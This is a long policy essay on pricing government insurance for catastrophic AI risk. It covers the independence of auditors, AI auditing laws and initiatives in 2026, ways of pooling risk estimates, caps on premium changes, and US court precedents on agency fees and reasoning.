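Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The borrower usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. This allows rating shopping, in which a borrower collects opinions from several agencies and uses the most favourable one.

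Shopping for the best rating inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of one rating step, the best of their three ratings will be about 0.85 steps too high on average. AI audits could have the same problem. If the premium credits based on honest auditors' scores vary with a standard deviation of 4% of the $65 million standard premium, a developer that picks the best of three audits saves an average of about $2.2 million a year without becoming safer.

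Two 2011 studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that rating agencies also bias their ratings. John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams inside one agency that assessed complex securities backed by bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. This second study fits the conflict-of-interest explanation especially well, because a difference in method alone would not obviously grow with the money involved.

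Reforms have mostly let issuers keep choosing their rating agency. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay up front. An agency could then give a bad rating without losing its fee, but the issuer could still go elsewhere next time. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some complex securities, but the final Dodd–Frank Act left that idea for further study. The Act did restrict the other services that agencies could sell to companies they rated.

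Financial auditing changed more. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor.

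### AI audits in late 2026

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the non-profit AVERI in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). That month, Brundage and many co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues that outsiders cannot reliably check developers' safety claims.

Under the paper's proposal, auditors would have secure access to non-public information and would examine the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use, protection against theft, and how managers make safety decisions. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings, and recommends the first as a baseline for all frontier AI. An insurer could use the levels to decide how much weight to give an audit, since a clean report based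 on a few documents is weaker evidence than one based on months inside the company.

AVERI accepts free use of developers' models but no cash from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Free access creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee would, though a developer could still withdraw it. Brundage has suggested that insurers working with AI developers could demand audits, according to The Decoder. This would not make the auditors more independent if each developer could still choose its own.

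Illinois will be the first American state to require such audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer therefore appoints the auditor and presumably pays it. The act takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act includes rules on access and on publishing the results, but exempts some information from freedom-of-information requests. These audits would give a premium setter regular evidence. But a developer can comply with a weak safety plan, so a clean compliance report doesn't show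 that the risk is low.

California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, describes the system as voluntary. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets the assessed company pay a verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule prevents a bonus for a good report, but it doesn't stop the company from hiring a different verifier after a bad one. The law gives verifiers no right of access to a developer. Verifiers must report their methods and any relevant funding changes to the agency and the legislature each year, but they don't have to report the findings of individual audits.

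The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not sell the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, while the state publishes information about the auditor. People can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the Attorney General. The law also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during an audit. An earlier version would have also banned them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, which would have made it harder for a developer to reward a friendly auditor. The law does not appoint auditors or set their fees.

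In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

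An evaluator who works inside a company could see failed tests and internal disputes that an annual visitor would miss, but she might also come to see things as the company does. Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can offset at least some of that bias. Before giving a credit for either promise, a premium setter should find out who selects and pays the evaluators, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can publish without the developer's consent.

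### A procedure for commissioning an audit

The premium setter should appoint the auditor, ideally by drawing at random from a list of qualified firms that have no recent business with the developer. The developer then couldn't shop for a good score or dismiss a firm that gave it a bad one. But auditors may start trying to please the premium setter instead. A private insurer with a monopoly on compulsory cover, for example, might prefer auditors who find reasons for surcharges. A separate body, such as a state registry, should therefore decide which firms are on the list. If conflict-of-interest rules leave only one eligible firm, a random draw achieves nothing, and the agency may have to train its own auditors.

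Each developer would pay the same amount into a pool, and the pool would pay the auditors. Five developers paying $1.3 million each would cover the $6.5 million inspection budget suggested earlier. Equal payments are better than a percentage of the final premium, which would shrink the audit budget whenever auditors recommended credits. However, an auditor paid a fixed fee keeps more of it by doing less work, so the agency should specify the minimum work in advance and pay separately for extra investigation when an auditor finds something alarming.

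Rotation limits how attached an auditor becomes to a client, and a new auditor may notice what the last one missed. But each change also loses what the old auditor had learned about the developer. If a firm needs six months to understand a developer's systems, it would spend half of a one-year appointment learning, but only a sixth of a three-year one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors have a lot to learn. Three years seems reasonable, with the end dates staggered so that the developers don't all change auditors at once.

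A second team should repeat part of every audit, rather than one developer's whole audit each year, which would leave the other four developers unchecked. Suppose an audit contains 40 tests and the auditor has falsified five of them. If the second team repeats eight at random, it has a 69% chance of picking at least one false result. If the auditor has falsified only one, the chance is 20%. The developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, since an update could change the results. Because few people can do this work, the second team may be a competitor of the first and have a reason to find fault.

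The agency could also plant problems and check whether auditors find them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The agency could give each auditor a practice model with a hidden flaw and pay a bonus to those who find it. This would reveal incompetence as well as dishonesty. But it would be costly to set up, and an auditor who finds a flaw in a practice model might still keep quiet about one in a paying developer's product.

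Some tests should be unannounced. In Gujarat the plants knew when the auditors would visit and could run their pollution controls that day, while the back-checks were a surprise. An AI auditor could send its attacks through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer wouldn't know a test was under way and the model might not either. The insurance contract should authorise this in advance, because otherwise the auditor might break the law or the developer's terms of use. Testing models that only the developer's staff can use would require letting auditors into secure systems at short notice, which also creates a security risk.

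The last safeguard is liability for false certification. Penalizing the auditor alone would not deter false reports enough. If the auditor makes a 20% profit on a fee of $1.3 million a year, losing ten years of work would cost it $2.6 million, while a false report could save the developer up to $32.5 million. The auditor may also be unable to pay a large judgment, as the developer may be after a catastrophe. The developer should therefore repay any credit it received because of a false report, whether or not it knew the report was false. If it knew and had a one in five chance of being caught, the total penalty would have to exceed $162.5 million to deter it.

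Heavy liability could also drive honest auditors away or make them fill their reports with disclaimers, because almost any clean report will look negligent after a catastrophe. The law should penalise an auditor for knowingly making false statements or claiming to have run tests it skipped, but not for missing a danger that a competent auditor could not have found. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need the auditor's working records, which the agency should hold from the day the audit ends.

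## Combining the estimates into one premium

An honest audit can show that one developer is riskier than another, but it doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. The agency can estimate that probability from an event tree, an expert panel and perhaps a market price, but these estimates will rarely match.

### What each source is good for

The event tree and the panel should supply most of the base probability, meaning the annual chance that an average developer causes a covered loss. An event tree omits scenarios nobody thought of. A panel can allow for those, but outsiders can't retrace its reasoning step by step.

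Market prices are more useful as a check than as part of the average. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout suggests that prediction markets might help a government set premiums, but thinks they need considerable work first. Catastrophe bonds should get no weight in the average, because the agency would have to guess the ratio of a bond's spread to its expected loss before it could extract a probability. The agency can still treat it as a warning if one developer's spread jumps and its rivals' spreads don't. It then uses audits to adjust the base up or down for each developer.

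Trout and colleagues propose a similar calculation for everyday AI insurance:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is how often incidents happen per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next three terms adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the industry that uses it, and the chance that one cause produces many claims at once. With a profit margin of 10%, the last step turns $45 million of expected cost into a $50 million premium.

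They would estimate severity partly by attacking the system to see how badly it can fail, and probability by simulating ordinary use. That works for failures like a customer-service agent granting refunds it shouldn't, but nobody can run enough simulations to observe a failure that costs $11 billion, so the probability has to come from the event tree and the panel. For the illustrative layer, severity is fixed at $10 billion and exposure is one developer for one year. If the agency prices each developer separately, the sector and accumulation terms drop out, leaving $10 billion × probability × audit factor.

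Multiplying terms makes it easy to reward one safeguard twice. If protection against theft lowers the probability in the event tree by 15% and also leads to an audit factor of 0.85, the developer's premium falls by 28%, even though the estimated probability fell by only 15%.

### The calculation from start to finish

Suppose the agency has revised its event tree and now estimates 0.2% a year. The median of the four imaginary experts is 0.65%, and the market price implies 1%. The agency weights these estimates 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 and averages their log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p ÷ (1 − p). *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this method logarithmic pooling and notes that it amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

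| Source | Probability | Log-odds | Weight | Log-odds × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree | 0.2% | −6.21 | 0.4 | −2.49 |
| Panel | 0.65% | −5.03 | 0.5 | −2.51 |
| Market | 1% | −4.60 | 0.1 | −0.46 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | −5.46 |

Log-odds of −5.46 convert to a probability of 0.424%, so the pure premium is $42.4 million. If the audits give one developer a factor of 0.85 and another 1.20, the first pays about $36 million and the second about $51 million before any load.

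Together these two pay 2.5% more than twice the base premium, because their factors average 1.025. If the base is right for the average developer, the agency should scale all the factors so that total premiums stay the same. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state body that reinsures home insurers, makes such a correction after applying its credits for storm-resistant buildings (*2026 Ratemaking Formula Report*, 2026).

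The weights matter, but within limits:

| Weights (event tree, panel, market) | Probability | Pure premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.30% | $30 million |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.42% | $42 million |
| Equal | 0.51% | $51 million |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.54% | $54 million |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.64% | $64 million |

A badly wrong source does more damage. With the original weights, this is the pure premium if one source's estimate is ten times lower or higher:

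| Source | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree | $17 million | $107 million |
| Panel | $13 million | $137 million |
| Market | $34 million | $54 million |

If one source's estimate is ten times too high, the premium is multiplied by 10 to the power of that source's weight, or about 3.2 for the panel and 1.3 for the market. The market's small weight limits how far a manipulator can move the premium, but manipulation can still be profitable. In the earlier example, a developer could halve the market price for about $300,000, which would save it about $2.8 million in premium. An agency that can't police trading should leave the market out of the average and use its price only to start a review. Leaving it out lowers the pure premium to about $39 million.

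### Which average to use

The ordinary weighted average of the three estimates is 0.505%, or $50.5 million. The agency has to justify charging $8 million less than that.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule is correct. The ordinary average is right when the sources are rival accounts, one of which is true. Averaging log-odds is right when the sources repeat the same evidence, or when two sources with independent evidence have both doubled their log-odds through overconfidence. In the paper's simulations, using one of these averages where the other was correct reduced accuracy only slightly. But the simulated sources mostly reported moderate probabilities, and the two averages differ proportionally more when the estimates are small and far apart.

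*Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, took the geometric mean of many simulated forecasts and put the risk of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, lower than the simple mean. A commenter objected that the geometric mean is the wrong way to combine probabilities across different possible worlds.

The objection seems right for a premium. The event tree and the panel are mostly rival accounts of the same danger, so the case for using the arithmetic mean within a panel applies here too. As within a panel, one very low estimate can pull a geometric average down too far. If ministers pressed the agency into cutting its estimate to 1 in 100,000, the premium based on average log-odds would fall from $42 million to $5 million, while the arithmetic mean would still give $43 million.

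An exaggerated estimate moves the ordinary average more than the log-odds average. If a competitor pushed the market price from 1% to 10%, the pure premium would rise by $90 million with the ordinary average and by $11 million with the log-odds average. Leaving the market out removes that problem. The ordinary average of the event tree and the panel, with their weights kept in the same proportion, is 0.45%, or $45 million. So the log-odds figure of $42 million is defensible but probably a little low.

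### Why the agency should not extremise

An average of several forecasts can be too moderate. If the forecasters each hold a different piece of evidence and all of it points the same way, the combined forecast should be more extreme than any individual one. Forecasters therefore often extremise the average, or push it towards 0% or 100%. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) found that a small push of this kind is more likely to improve one common type of average than to harm it.

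The same adjustment would greatly reduce a catastrophe premium. Multiplying the pooled log-odds by 1.5 would lower the probability from 0.42% to 0.028% and the pure premium to $2.8 million. The adjustment always moves probabilities away from 50%, so it shrinks every small probability, even when all the sources give higher estimates than people usually do.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, extremise the average by pushing it away from the prior. The prior is the estimate everyone would have made without any special information. With three experts, if each one's information adds less when more is already known, averaging guarantees 52% of the possible improvement over the prior and extremising guarantees 60%. If the experts all know the same thing, it is best not to extremise.

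This requires a prior that people accept. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives the example of rain in Phoenix, where everyone might agree that it rains on 10% of days. There is no agreed prior for AI catastrophes, and the premium depends heavily on which one is used. If the three sources had entirely independent evidence, the correct method would be to multiply their odds and divide twice by the prior odds. With a prior of 1%, the combined probability would be 0.13% and the pure premium $13 million. With a prior of 0.1%, the same estimates would give 11.7% and $1.2 billion.

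### When the sources read one another

Each source's weight matches its influence on the pooled estimate only if the sources form their estimates separately. Suppose the panel reached its 0.65% by starting at 2.1%, reading the 0.2% from the agency's event tree, and moving halfway towards it in log-odds. The event tree's real weight would be 0.65, with 0.4 counted directly and another 0.25 through the panel. If the panel had answered before reading the agency's figure, the log-odds pool would have been 0.76% and the pure premium $76 million instead of $42 million.

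The panel may have been sensible to move its estimate toward the event tree's, since the event tree could contain facts the panel lacked. But averaging the two afterwards is a mistake because it counts the event tree twice. Traders may also have read both estimates, so a market price close to them doesn't necessarily confirm them.

*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who talk to colleagues before reporting to a decision-maker who can't observe those conversations. The conversations change the combined forecast's precision even when every expert is unbiased and equally well informed. Reweighting the forecasts can't fully fix this because, as *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out, any weight on a forecast applies to both its shared and its private information. Tammet and colleagues tested two sources that shared one observation and each had one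 private observation. No single correction to the log-odds removed the error, because the right correction varied from case to case.

The agency can prevent some of the copying. It should seal its own estimate until the panel has answered, and use market prices from before it publishes either one. The panel will still need the agency's test results and incident records, but the agency can share those without its estimate. Each estimate should also come with a list of the evidence behind it. If the event tree and the panel both rely on the same test of a developer's security, a flaw in that test would make both of them wrong. Some copying will remain because people will remember last year's premium.

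### Rules for disagreement

The agency should publish the weights before it receives the estimates, along with a rule for what happens if a source drops out. The Florida fund is a useful but imperfect precedent. For 2026 it ranked the results of six approved hurricane models from lowest to highest and weighted them 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, so no modeller has a fixed share and an outlier counts for little. The previous year it had used five models, weighted 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%. It published the new weights in the same report as the rates they produced. That doesn't mean the fund chose the weights to suit the rates, but if an AI agency did the same, a developer whose bill had just risen would suspect it of doing so.

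Ranking works only with several comparable estimates, so an AI agency could use it to combine competing event trees before bringing in the panel. The agency could also follow the fund's practice of openly adding a percentage for what the models leave out. The fund adds 5% for hurricanes, but the addition for AI would probably have to be much larger.

A wide gap between the sources' estimates should trigger a review, for example when the highest is at least ten times the lowest. In the worked example it is five times the lowest, so that threshold would not be met. Reviewers would check whether the sources had interpreted the definition of a covered loss differently, whether one knew of an incident the others didn't, and whether somebody had manipulated the market price. The developer would pay a provisional premium during the review and settle the difference later with interest, so that neither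 side gained from delay. Reviewers should also look at unusually close agreement, since the sources may have copied one another.

### Limits on change, and emergency repricing

Insurers often limit how fast premiums can rise. The Florida fund limits the overall rate change for each type of business to 15% a year. The federal flood insurance programme caps most annual increases at 18% but passes on decreases immediately, according to FEMA's *Understanding Risk Rating 2.0* (2025).

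Such caps can keep premiums too low to reflect the risk for years. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the median flood premium was $689 a year in December 2022 and would have to rise to $1,288 to reflect the full risk. With increases of 18% a year, that would take four years. About 9% of policyholders will eventually need increases of more than 300%, which would take at least nine years.

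AI risk could change much faster. If a new model quadrupled a developer's probability of a covered loss, the pure premium should rise from $42 million to about $170 million, but an 18% cap would hold it at $50 million. The agency should therefore cap only premium changes that come from new opinions or methods, such as a change in the panel's membership, and not those that come from what the developer has built or done. It could let the capped changes raise the premium by at most a half or lower it by at most a third in one year, which is a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

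Those changes also can't wait for the annual renewal. The contract should list the events that trigger a price review, such as the theft of a model, an incident above a stated size, or the release of a clearly more capable model. Trout's fee per training run automatically adds a charge for a new model but not for an incident. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating performance tests about every quarter, which would give the agency regular dates for smaller adjustments.

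If a model released halfway through the year tripled the risk, the developer would owe $21 million for the first half and $64 million for the second. The developer should get the new price before it decides whether to release the model. After an incident, the agency could rerun its event tree within days and charge a provisional premium until the panel met. The Florida fund uses preset factors to adjust its rates during the year if it buys reinsurance, but those factors reflect a change in its costs, which is far easier to measure than a change in risk.

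### Checking the system over time

Waiting for catastrophes is a poor way to check a 0.42% estimate. With five developers, the chance of ten years without a covered loss is 81% if the estimate is right and 11% if the true risk is ten times higher. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends working out in advance whether the expected data could separate good forecasts from bad ones. Its simulations of events with a probability of 0.1% used between 2,000 and 20,000 forecasts, and five developers would take 400 years to produce even 2,000 annual results.

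Lesser incidents give faster feedback on the estimates. Suppose the event tree and the panel both give each developer a 20% annual chance of a loss above $100 million. Five developers would then be expected to have four such losses in total over four years. If they had ten, the 20% estimate would almost certainly be too low, since it would produce ten or more losses only about 0.3% of the time.

The agency should score rare and common events separately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who is perfect on rare events gets a worse overall Brier score than one who knows nothing about them but is moderately good on questions with even odds. The logarithmic score gives more weight than the Brier score to errors in probabilities near zero. But even a perfect record on $100 million losses wouldn't show how often such losses grow into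 catastrophes.

Test questions like those used to weight experts can also reveal carelessness, if the agency hides them among the real ones. The agency could also check for consistency by asking for the same probability in two forms. A chance of 0.42% a year for one developer implies about 19% for five developers over ten years, so a panel that gives 0.42% for the first and 5% for the second has contradicted itself. Passing these tests shows that forecasters are careful and consistent, but their estimates of catastrophe risk could still be wrong.

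The agency can also ask private insurers to quote for a small slice of the layer, perhaps $50 million, on the same terms, but their prices would include loads. An insurer that wants $600,000 for that slice, or 1.2% of the cover, may believe the probability is 0.4% and charge three times the expected loss. A state price below the private one is therefore weak evidence of underpricing. Fineout (2026) reports in *Florida Cat Fund in ‘strong position’ before hurricane season* that the Florida fund generally charges less than private reinsurers.

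Differences between quotes are more informative. If insurers want twice as much to cover one developer as another, and the agency charges both the same, its auditors may have missed something. The insurers could be reacting to reputation, though. They could also copy the agency's premiums if those are already public, so the agency should collect the quotes before publishing.

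## Defending the premium in court

A developer that receives a $50 million bill from an agency has good reason to challenge it. Under American federal law, the developer could argue that the agency had no authority to charge a premium, that Congress could not delegate that authority, that the agency followed the wrong procedure, or that it gave poor reasons for the amount. A private insurer's prices would mostly raise questions of state law, which generally forbids rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

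### Fee or tax

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) estimated that regulating cable television cost it $1,145,400 a year, and tried to recover the money by charging cable companies 30 cents per subscriber under a 1952 statute that lets federal agencies charge for their services. In *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court made the FCC reconsider the fee because the statute allowed charges only for benefits to the payer, and some of the regulation protected the public. The Court added that a lawmaker who "wants to discourage the activity" may make a charge heavy, but that such a charge is in the nature of a tax.

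A catastrophe premium is partly a fee and partly a tax in this sense. Suppose a small developer could pay only $4 billion above its retention before going bankrupt. A $10 billion layer of cover saves it at most $4 billion, so at an annual probability of 0.5% the cover is worth about $20 million a year to the developer. The other $30 million of the $50 million pure premium pays for compensation that victims would otherwise not receive. A charge for harm above the layer would give the developer no cover. An agency that relied on the 1952 statute would probably lose in court.

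Congress can avoid the problem by writing a clear law. In 1986 it told the Secretary of Transportation to fund pipeline safety programmes by charging pipeline operators. One operator paid its $53,023.52 charge under protest and sued, arguing that the charge was a tax and that Congress could delegate its taxing power only under much stricter limits, if at all. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the operator in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), holding that the usual limits on delegation apply even if the charge is a tax. It read the cable case as requiring only that Congress clearly state that it intends to make companies pay for costs that don't directly benefit them.

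A general power to regulate AI would be a weak basis for a premium. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a law letting the president "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. An AI insurance act should name the charge, specify who pays it, and state that it may exceed what the coverage is worth to the developer. If Congress put the charge in the tax code, a developer would generally have to pay first and sue for a refund, which would protect the fund's income during a lawsuit.

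### How much Congress can leave to the agency

Congress may let an agency set a charge if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a policy and limits that a court can enforce. In the leading recent case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the funding scheme for telephone and internet subsidies that go to rural areas, schools and others. Telecommunications companies pay for the subsidies at a rate that the FCC adjusts every quarter. Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025) explains that the statute limits the FCC to collecting what is "sufficient" to support the programmes. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected the argument that every law that raises revenue needs a numerical limit, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation’s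 Reckoning for Another Day*.

An instruction to charge "the expected cost of covered losses" would constrain an agency less than the FCC's similar instruction does. The FCC can compare its charges with what the subsidies cost, but an AI agency would have only estimates, and the imaginary panel's individual answers imply pure premiums from $10 million to $300 million. Courts would probably still uphold the instruction. In the pipeline case, the Supreme Court listed vaguer instructions that it had upheld, including a wartime power to set prices that were "generally fair and equitable".

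The pipeline law also had limits that an AI law could not copy. The Secretary could not set fees case by case, but a premium based on each developer's safety has to differ between developers. Total fees also could not exceed 105% of the programmes' budget. A similar cap based on what an AI fund pays out would keep premiums far below the expected loss in most years. Congress could instead set a maximum rate, require the agency to use one published method for every developer, and forbid spending the premiums on anything but the fund's purposes. Three justices dissented in 2025, so these limits would be useful protection if the Court became stricter.

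### Letting a panel, an index or a market fix the amount

A developer could also object that the agency had handed the decision to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives fix wages and hours for other producers. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed prices and a government commission approved or changed them.

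The telecommunications fund follows the second pattern. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a private company calculates contribution rates and collects the money but is subordinate to the FCC. The lower court had thought that the delegations from Congress to the FCC and from the FCC to the company were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The Supreme Court found the company's role lawful because the FCC kept the final decision, and it held that combining two lawful delegations does not make them unlawful.

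An expert panel can therefore recommend a probability if the agency can change it. Trout's survey is legally riskier because rival developers' answers would count towards each developer's fee. If the average automatically became the fee, a developer could argue that it was in the same position as the small coal producers of 1936. To reduce this risk, the agency could leave out rivals' answers, formally adopt the panel's figure and give its own reasons.

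Legislatures often tie payments to interest rates or consumer prices, which no single company controls. A rule that automatically tied the premium to a thin catastrophe market would be much harder to defend, because a competitor could double the market price by staking about $50,400. If the premium depended on a safety index run by a non-profit, the index's owner could change the premium by changing the grading next year. The agency should therefore adopt a specific edition of the index and decide separately whether to adopt the next one.

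### What the end of deference changes

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may still consider the agency's view, but they must decide for themselves what the statute means.

This could greatly affect the load. Suppose Congress tells the agency to charge "the expected cost of covered losses", and the agency interprets "cost" to include the return that a private insurer would need on its capital. In the earlier example, that reading raises the premium from $110 million to $910 million. Before 2024, the agency could have won by showing that its reading was reasonable. Now it must persuade the judge that its reading is the best one, which would be difficult if no investor had put up any capital. Other questions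 of meaning would include whether a settlement counts as a covered loss and whether the premium may reflect misuse of a stolen model.

*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review an agency's factual findings and predictions. An annual probability of 0.5% or 1% is a prediction, not an interpretation of the statute, so a judge should still ask only whether the agency reasoned adequately. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, for example to choose the exposure base, and the court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion.

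### Procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and respond to the important ones. Its definition of a rule includes setting future rates, but it exempts some matters relating to government benefits and contracts. A developer and an agency could spend a year arguing over whether government insurance is exempt, so Congress should require public comment on the method for setting premiums.

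An AI agency should publish the structure of its event tree, the panel's questions and its rule for combining estimates before it fixes any premium. Publishing the final formula without the data and model behind it would not be enough. In 2007 a federal appeals court cancelled parts of a rule on truckers' working hours because the agency had not let the public comment on the method behind the crash-risk model it used to justify longer hours.

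Individual premiums need a quicker process than the public rule that sets the method. The agency could send each developer a draft premium with the reasons for every surcharge, give it 30 days to respond, and have officials who didn't prepare the draft decide disputes. It would settle arguments about the method once, when it makes the rule, so developers could dispute only how the agency applied the method to them.

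### How good the reasons must be

The test of an agency's reasoning comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency doubted that the rule would save many lives, because carmakers planned to fit about 99% of cars with automatic belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court rejected the cancellation because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

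Under *State Farm*, an agency's decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. The agency must defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, not with new ones its lawyers supply later.

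An uncertain estimate can pass this test. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would release zero radiation after it was sealed in a permanent repository, although no such repository existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption because the Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and had used cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same table of environmental effects. The Court held that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

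This is the best precedent for an AI agency, but it does little to make the premium accurate. Zero was hardly anyone's best estimate of the leakage, and a court that deferred in the same way could uphold a premium that was far too low.

In the Benzene case (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that cut permitted workplace exposure to benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. The workplace safety agency had not estimated the risk at the existing limit, relying largely on an assumption that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, concluded that the statute required the agency to find a significant risk before it acted. He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, while one in a thousand might well be significant. The agency didn't have to be certain, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable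 scientists supported them.

That requirement came from the workplace statute, so it would bind an AI agency only if Congress used similar language. Still, an agency would be unwise to argue that any chance of catastrophe justifies any premium. It would be much safer relying on a supported finding that the chance is 1 in 200 a year.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, demanded more in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Environmental Protection Agency had banned nearly all asbestos products, estimating that the ban would cost $450–800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted. The court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not shown, as the statute then required, that milder controls would fail. It also faulted the agency for changing its method of estimating exposure after the hearings closed and for relying on benefits after 2000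 without quantifying them.

The court accepted that unquantified benefits could decide a close case, but not that they could outweigh very large costs. An AI agency would face a similar objection if it added a charge for scenarios missing from its event tree. A small addition, like the 5% in Florida's hurricane fund, would be easy to defend. To triple the premium, the agency would need evidence, such as how often past risk models had missed the cause of a disaster.

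In *MetLife v. FSOC* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned a decision by a council of federal financial regulators that distress at the insurer MetLife could threaten the country's financial stability. She found that the council had assumed MetLife was in distress, although it had promised in its own guidance to assess how vulnerable the company was. It had also not projected what other firms would lose, and had refused to consider what its decision would cost MetLife. The council had therefore estimated neither the probability nor the size of the loss, the two numbers needed to calculate a pure premium. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, so no higher court has reviewed the ruling.

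### The challenge to federal flood premiums

The case most similar to a lawsuit over an AI premium concerns Risk Rating 2.0, the method that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, has used since 2021 to price flood insurance. The previous method relied on flood zones and assumed a 1% annual chance of flooding. The new method estimates the risk to each property with commercial catastrophe models and other data. Some of the data comes from third parties that FEMA has not disclosed, according to *Flooding the Zone*, by Caudle, Dowler and Hornstein.

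Ten states and many local bodies in Louisiana sued in June 2023. An AI developer could adapt most of their claims:

| Claim against FEMA | Version a developer might use |
|---|---|
| The public cannot see how flood frequency affects a premium | The agency hides how test results affect the premium |
| The model ignores levees and other protection | The model ignores the developer's safeguards |
| Rates reflect future climate change, not today's risk | The premium reflects models that don't exist yet |
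| FEMA skipped public comment | The agency changed its event tree without notice |
| FEMA ignored people who had relied on the old rates | The developer bought safeguards to earn credits that the agency then withdrew |

The third claim could be strong against an agency that used a ten-year forecast to price one year of cover. The agency can avoid it by asking its experts only about losses within the policy period, including losses from models the developer is likely to release in that time.

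In March 2024 Judge Darrel Papillion let the ten states and three Louisiana parishes continue their lawsuit. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Louisiana v. Mayorkas*, he dismissed the environmental-review claims and, without considering who was likely to win, refused to suspend the new rates during the case. He found that restoring the old system would not be "nearly as simple or harmless" as the plaintiffs claimed. FEMA had told him that it had disabled the old rating system, according to The Levee Was Dry, a law blog.

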